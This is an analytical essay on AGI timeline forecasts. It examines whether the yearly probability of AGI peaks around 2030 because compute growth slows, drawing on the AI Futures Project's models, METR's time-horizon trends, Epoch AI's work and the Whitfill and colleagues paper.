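All three men have a commercial interest in such predictions, which help to justify spending tens of billions of dollars on chips. They have less reason to promote the second part of the argument, that AGI will come much later if it doesn't come by about 2030. That claim might encourage investors to hurry, but it also implies that growth will slow soon afterwards, so their silence about it is poor evidence that they reject it.

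Amodei made a narrower forecast in 2025, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. When Patel asked about it in a 2026 interview, Amodei said it had come true at Anthropic but not everywhere. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, calls the prediction clearly wrong but closer to the truth than forecasts that AI would do little for programming. In the same interview, Amodei argued that AI could automate software engineering without becoming good at work that is hard to check. Patel challenged this argument, but by November he was making a similar one about AI research.

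Commercial interest doesn't explain every forecast of early AGI. Paul Christiano invented the main method for training AI on human feedback, and had recently joined OpenAI's board when he spoke to Patel as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He saw a one in three chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He also wanted AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models from theft, a policy unlikely to help OpenAI's sales.

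Two OpenAI co-founders who had since left the company gave Patel more cautious views in late 2025. The Dwarkesh Podcast titled its October interview with Andrej Karpathy *AGI is still a decade away*, which conflicts with AGI arriving by about 2030 but leaves open that it comes much later. In November Ilya Sutskever said that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. Patel had expected that change only after 2030. If it has already begun, the end of fast compute growth should affect the odds of AGI less than he thought.

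### How the phrase spread

Patel published a four-and-a-half-hour interview with Aschenbrenner in June 2024, the month *Situational Awareness* came out. He used the phrase "2030, or bust" in a May 2025 conversation with Douglas and Bricken, and his June essay brought it to a larger audience. The essay is the most popular entry on the podcast's list of top posts, with 1,454 likes.

The deadline became more exact over time. Aschenbrenner's addendum gave the scale-up five to ten years, or until 2034 at the latest, but by August 2025 the newsletter TheSequence had run the headline *2030 or Bust?*. The argument's meaning also changed. The newsletter's opening says that scaling might produce AGI by 2030, after which shortages of computing power will force researchers to look for better algorithms. It presents the slowdown as a reason to work on new ideas and doesn't mention that the yearly odds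 of reaching AGI would fall.

The argument spread among a small group of people, and Patel had interviewed Shulman, Aschenbrenner, Erdil, Besiroglu and Douglas before he wrote his own version. Their agreement that the odds fall after 2030 is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached that conclusion independently.

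## Forecasters who put the compute slowdown into their models

Some forecasters treat the compute slowdown as one input to a numerical model, alongside the growth of research staff, the help AI gives researchers and the difficulty of the task. Because the inputs are uncertain, they run many simulations, as Epoch AI did in its 2024 report. The result is a distribution of dates for AGI, from which anyone can calculate how the probability of its arrival changes from year to year. Forecasters can also change the compute input alone to see how far the dates move.

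### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 alongside Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Chips would improve 1.35x a year and chip production would grow 1.65x a year, limited mainly by packaging and memory. The leading AI company's share of the total would also grow 1.5x a year, so its own compute would grow about 3.4x a year.

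Dean expected a slowdown after 2027, when a shortage of processor wafers would cut the growth of chip production to about 1.25x a year. If the leading company's share also stopped rising, its compute would eventually grow only 1.35 × 1.25 = 1.7x a year, less than half the earlier pace when measured in orders of magnitude. The slowdown doesn't affect the story in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives before it begins.

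According to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a separate scenario about Europe's place in AI, this 2025 projection reached 435 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing by 2030. Dean's table has 9 GW in 2024 and 62 GW in 2027, which is growth of 1.9x a year. Three more years at that rate would give about 435 GW, so the 2030 figure includes no slowdown in power growth, which is hard to reconcile with Dean's warning about wafers.

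The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast to 300 GW by 2030, according to a draft of Europe 2031's forecast. That implies growth of 1.7x a year from Dean's 62 GW. The final version attributes the reduction to supply-chain bottlenecks, mainly the scarcity of lithography machines. It puts growth in AI computing at 3.4x a year historically, 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, when the total would be about 370 GW.

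The lower figure may already be too low. The world had about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice what Dean projected. If it adds as much each year as Dylan Patel expected in August 2026, it will have at least 270 GW by the end of 2029. Dean's chip projection was much closer. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then.

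### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model first predicts when AI could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, a milestone the project calls Automated Coder. It then predicts how soon AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which amounts to AGI.

The forecasters start from METR's measurements of time horizon. They choose the time horizon that they think corresponds to an Automated Coder and estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach it. Slower growth in compute or staff delays the milestone, and AI's help with research brings it forward. In most of their settings, each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. They argue that this has to happen eventually, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never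 reach.

On median settings, the AI Futures Project's earlier model gave January 2027 for a slightly stronger coding milestone than the new model's, which is projected for December 2031. The project attributes about one year of the roughly five-year difference to slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff. It attributes about two years to expecting less help from AI before AI can do all the coding, and the rest to counting the compute that experiments need and to smaller changes. The one-year figure comes from comparing two projections of compute, so it doesn't measure the full effect of the slowdown, but it suggests that the slowdown isn't the main influence on the date.

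A single assumption about time horizons can matter far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in its own. Changing the one that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller range in his own test. When he assumed that doublings never become easier, the date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the time horizon doubles every four months, it moved back to 2030.

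The slowdown could have more effect after AI has automated coding. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, estimated how fast AI would then improve if only its skill at choosing experiments changed. On his median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before, so AI couldn't keep accelerating without more compute. The doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations, but in some others the acceleration stopped until developers had more chips. A company might therefore automate its coding before growth in compute slows and still have to wait for new factories to reach AGI.

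Epoch AI's interactive model caps how far algorithms can improve on those of 2023, with a default range taken from an internal poll. Algorithmic progress slows towards zero as it approaches the cap. *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI model of AI and the economy, has no fixed date for a slowdown. Adding computing capacity quickly costs extra, but AI that automates more work also increases economic output, which can pay for more chips. The model therefore includes the exception to the two-part claim. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

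### The 2026 updates

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their medians for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one.

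A second update, later in the year, added two other estimates of the date, one extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and the other from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI already doubled programmers' speed, a gain of 1x over working without it. He thought the gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed of 20x, a gain of 19x. Growing from 1x to 19x takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which from summer 2026 leads to spring 2028. On that path, coding is automated before most forecasters expect growth in compute to slow.

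All three methods gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project hadn't updated its compute projections since December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast for this update, now expected more investment in AI than those projections assumed.

The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. A government pause would lower the yearly probability of AGI even if chips were plentiful. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends such a delay but doesn't predict it.

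### Whether the yearly probability peaks near 2030

The forecasters publish the chances of reaching a milestone by certain dates, and the average yearly probability between those dates can be calculated from them. The first three rows below are for an Automated Coder. The last row uses the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Todd's critics cited. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, with a 25% chance by 2032.

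| Forecast | Earlier period | Yearly probability | Later period | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's model, December 2025 | 2026 to late 2030 | 13% | late 2030 to 2062 | 5% |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | mid-2027 to mid-2032 | 11% | mid-2032 to 2085 | 3% |
| Halstead's own view, 2026 | mid-2026 to 2029 | 23% | 2030 to 2034 | 13% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2023 to 2032 | 3.1% | 2032 to 2047 | 2.7% |

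In the three forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the yearly probability falls after about 2030, which is consistent with the two-part claim. Lifland gave only about 7% a year for the year and a half before mid-2027, so his odds rise first and then fall. The figures are too coarse to show the exact year of the peak, and they cover very different lengths of time. Lifland's 3% is an average over half a century, so his odds for the mid-2030s could be much higher.

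Halstead's odds fall less than the other forecasters'. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. These imply that if there is no Automated Coder by January 2030, there is still a 50% chance of one in the next five years.

The survey's combined forecast has almost no peak. Individual respondents may still have expected a peak, since averaging forecasts that peak in different years gives a flatter curve. Their answers also depended heavily on wording, with a median of 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. Erdil's 2025 forecast is a better example of nearly flat odds, because it comes from one person who expected growth in compute to slow.

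The yearly probability of AGI in a forecast can fall without a compute slowdown, so a fall alone is not evidence of one. Suppose AGI is either easy, with a 20% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 2% chance, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. The yearly probability starts at 11%. If ten years pass without AGI, it is probably hard, and the yearly probability has fallen to about 4%. The same thing happens in any model with a wide range of settings, because the simulations in which AGI arrives early are ruled out first.

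Both effects occur in the AI Futures Model. When a reader asked how its uncertainty would change over time, the AI Futures Project answered that later dates are more spread out partly because of the shape of the distribution and partly because compute and staff grow more slowly further ahead. To separate the two effects, the forecasters would have to run the model again with compute growing at its present rate throughout. Lifland's own adjustments are a third cause. He moved the date by which the chance reaches 90% from 2062 to 2085, which accounts for much of the difference between 5% and 3% a year in the table.

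### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

The paper by Whitfill and colleagues isolates the effect of compute more cleanly but relies on a strong assumption. Its rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute depends on two links.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. In the model families they tested, multiplying training compute by ten raised the time horizon about 2.8-fold.
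2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. New ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps multiplying. For OpenAI, an estimate they cite implies that a tenfold increase in this compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient.

Together, these figures mean that ten times as much compute for both training and experiments raises the time horizon nearly eightfold.

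They estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. For years after 2030, they extended the growth rate from 2029 to 2030.

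The slowdown then delays AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability by four years, from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher reliability takes longer to reach, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The same is true of longer tasks, so the delay is largest for the abilities closest to AGI.

When the researchers allowed for the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, the projected delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. That result relies on only two families of models, both small by today's standards, so it mainly shows how sensitive the forecast is to this adjustment.

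The model's main omission is research labour, and with it the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. An appendix adds human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. With them included, halving the growth rate of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because hiring makes up for very little of the loss.

AI labour could grow much faster than a human staff. By the appendix's figures, research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI is speeding up programmers, combined with staff growth, gives growth of about 5x over the next year. If all research labour grew that fast, it would offset roughly four fifths of the slowdown. The real effect is probably smaller because coding is only part of research, but forecasters can no longer safely leave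 it out.

### METR's faster trend

The paper also assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, but they now grow much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for METR that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half of the time, up from about an hour in March 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

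The faster rate seems to be real. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis of its time horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. One kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though that is only about four months of progress at the present pace. He couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

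Compute alone can't explain the change. In the proportional model, the growth rate of time horizons can nearly double only if the growth rate of compute does too, and Epoch AI's figures show no such speedup. Forecasters have suggested two main causes, which have opposite implications for what happens after 2030.

One is a rapid increase in reinforcement learning from a low starting point. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of compute. Kokotajlo had made a similar prediction in December 2025. METR's trend showed no sign of slowing by November 2026. If the predictions are right but early, the present pace is another one-time gain, and the yearly probability of AGI would fall more steeply when it ends.

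The other is AI's help with research, the main cause of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3x to 3x around METR's central estimate of roughly 2x. If AI is the main cause, progress depends less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, so a compute slowdown would lower the odds by less.

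Either way, faster progress now affects how much a later slowdown can delay AGI. Suppose AGI, or the step that leads to it, requires AI that completes one-year tasks 80% of the time, which is Kokotajlo's bar for an Automated Coder. In September 2026 the best models could complete tasks of about three hours at that reliability. The table is based on a working year of 2,000 hours and the assumption that the growth rate of time horizons halves at the start of 2029.

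| Doubling time until 2029 | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | early 2032 | spring 2035 | about 3 years |
| 3.6 months | mid-2029 | start of 2030 | about 6 months |

The new pace would shift most of the remaining progress from after the slowdown to before it. Even after its growth rate halved, the time horizon would double about every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025. Month-long tasks at 50% reliability, which the slowdown delayed to 2033 in Whitfill and colleagues' projection, would arrive around September 2027.

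This supports the first part of the claim, that AGI is likely by about 2030, but less strongly than the dates suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. An AI could complete year-long programming projects and still be poor at the open-ended work that AGI would also have to do.

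The effect on the second part depends on why AGI failed to arrive. If AI had narrowly fallen short of AGI, it would already be doing much of the research, and the yearly probability of AGI might stay high despite the slowdown. If AI could do year-long software projects in 2031 and AGI still seemed far away, the obstacle would probably be something that neither longer time horizons nor more compute had fixed. The yearly probability would then be low, and building chips faster would do little to raise it.
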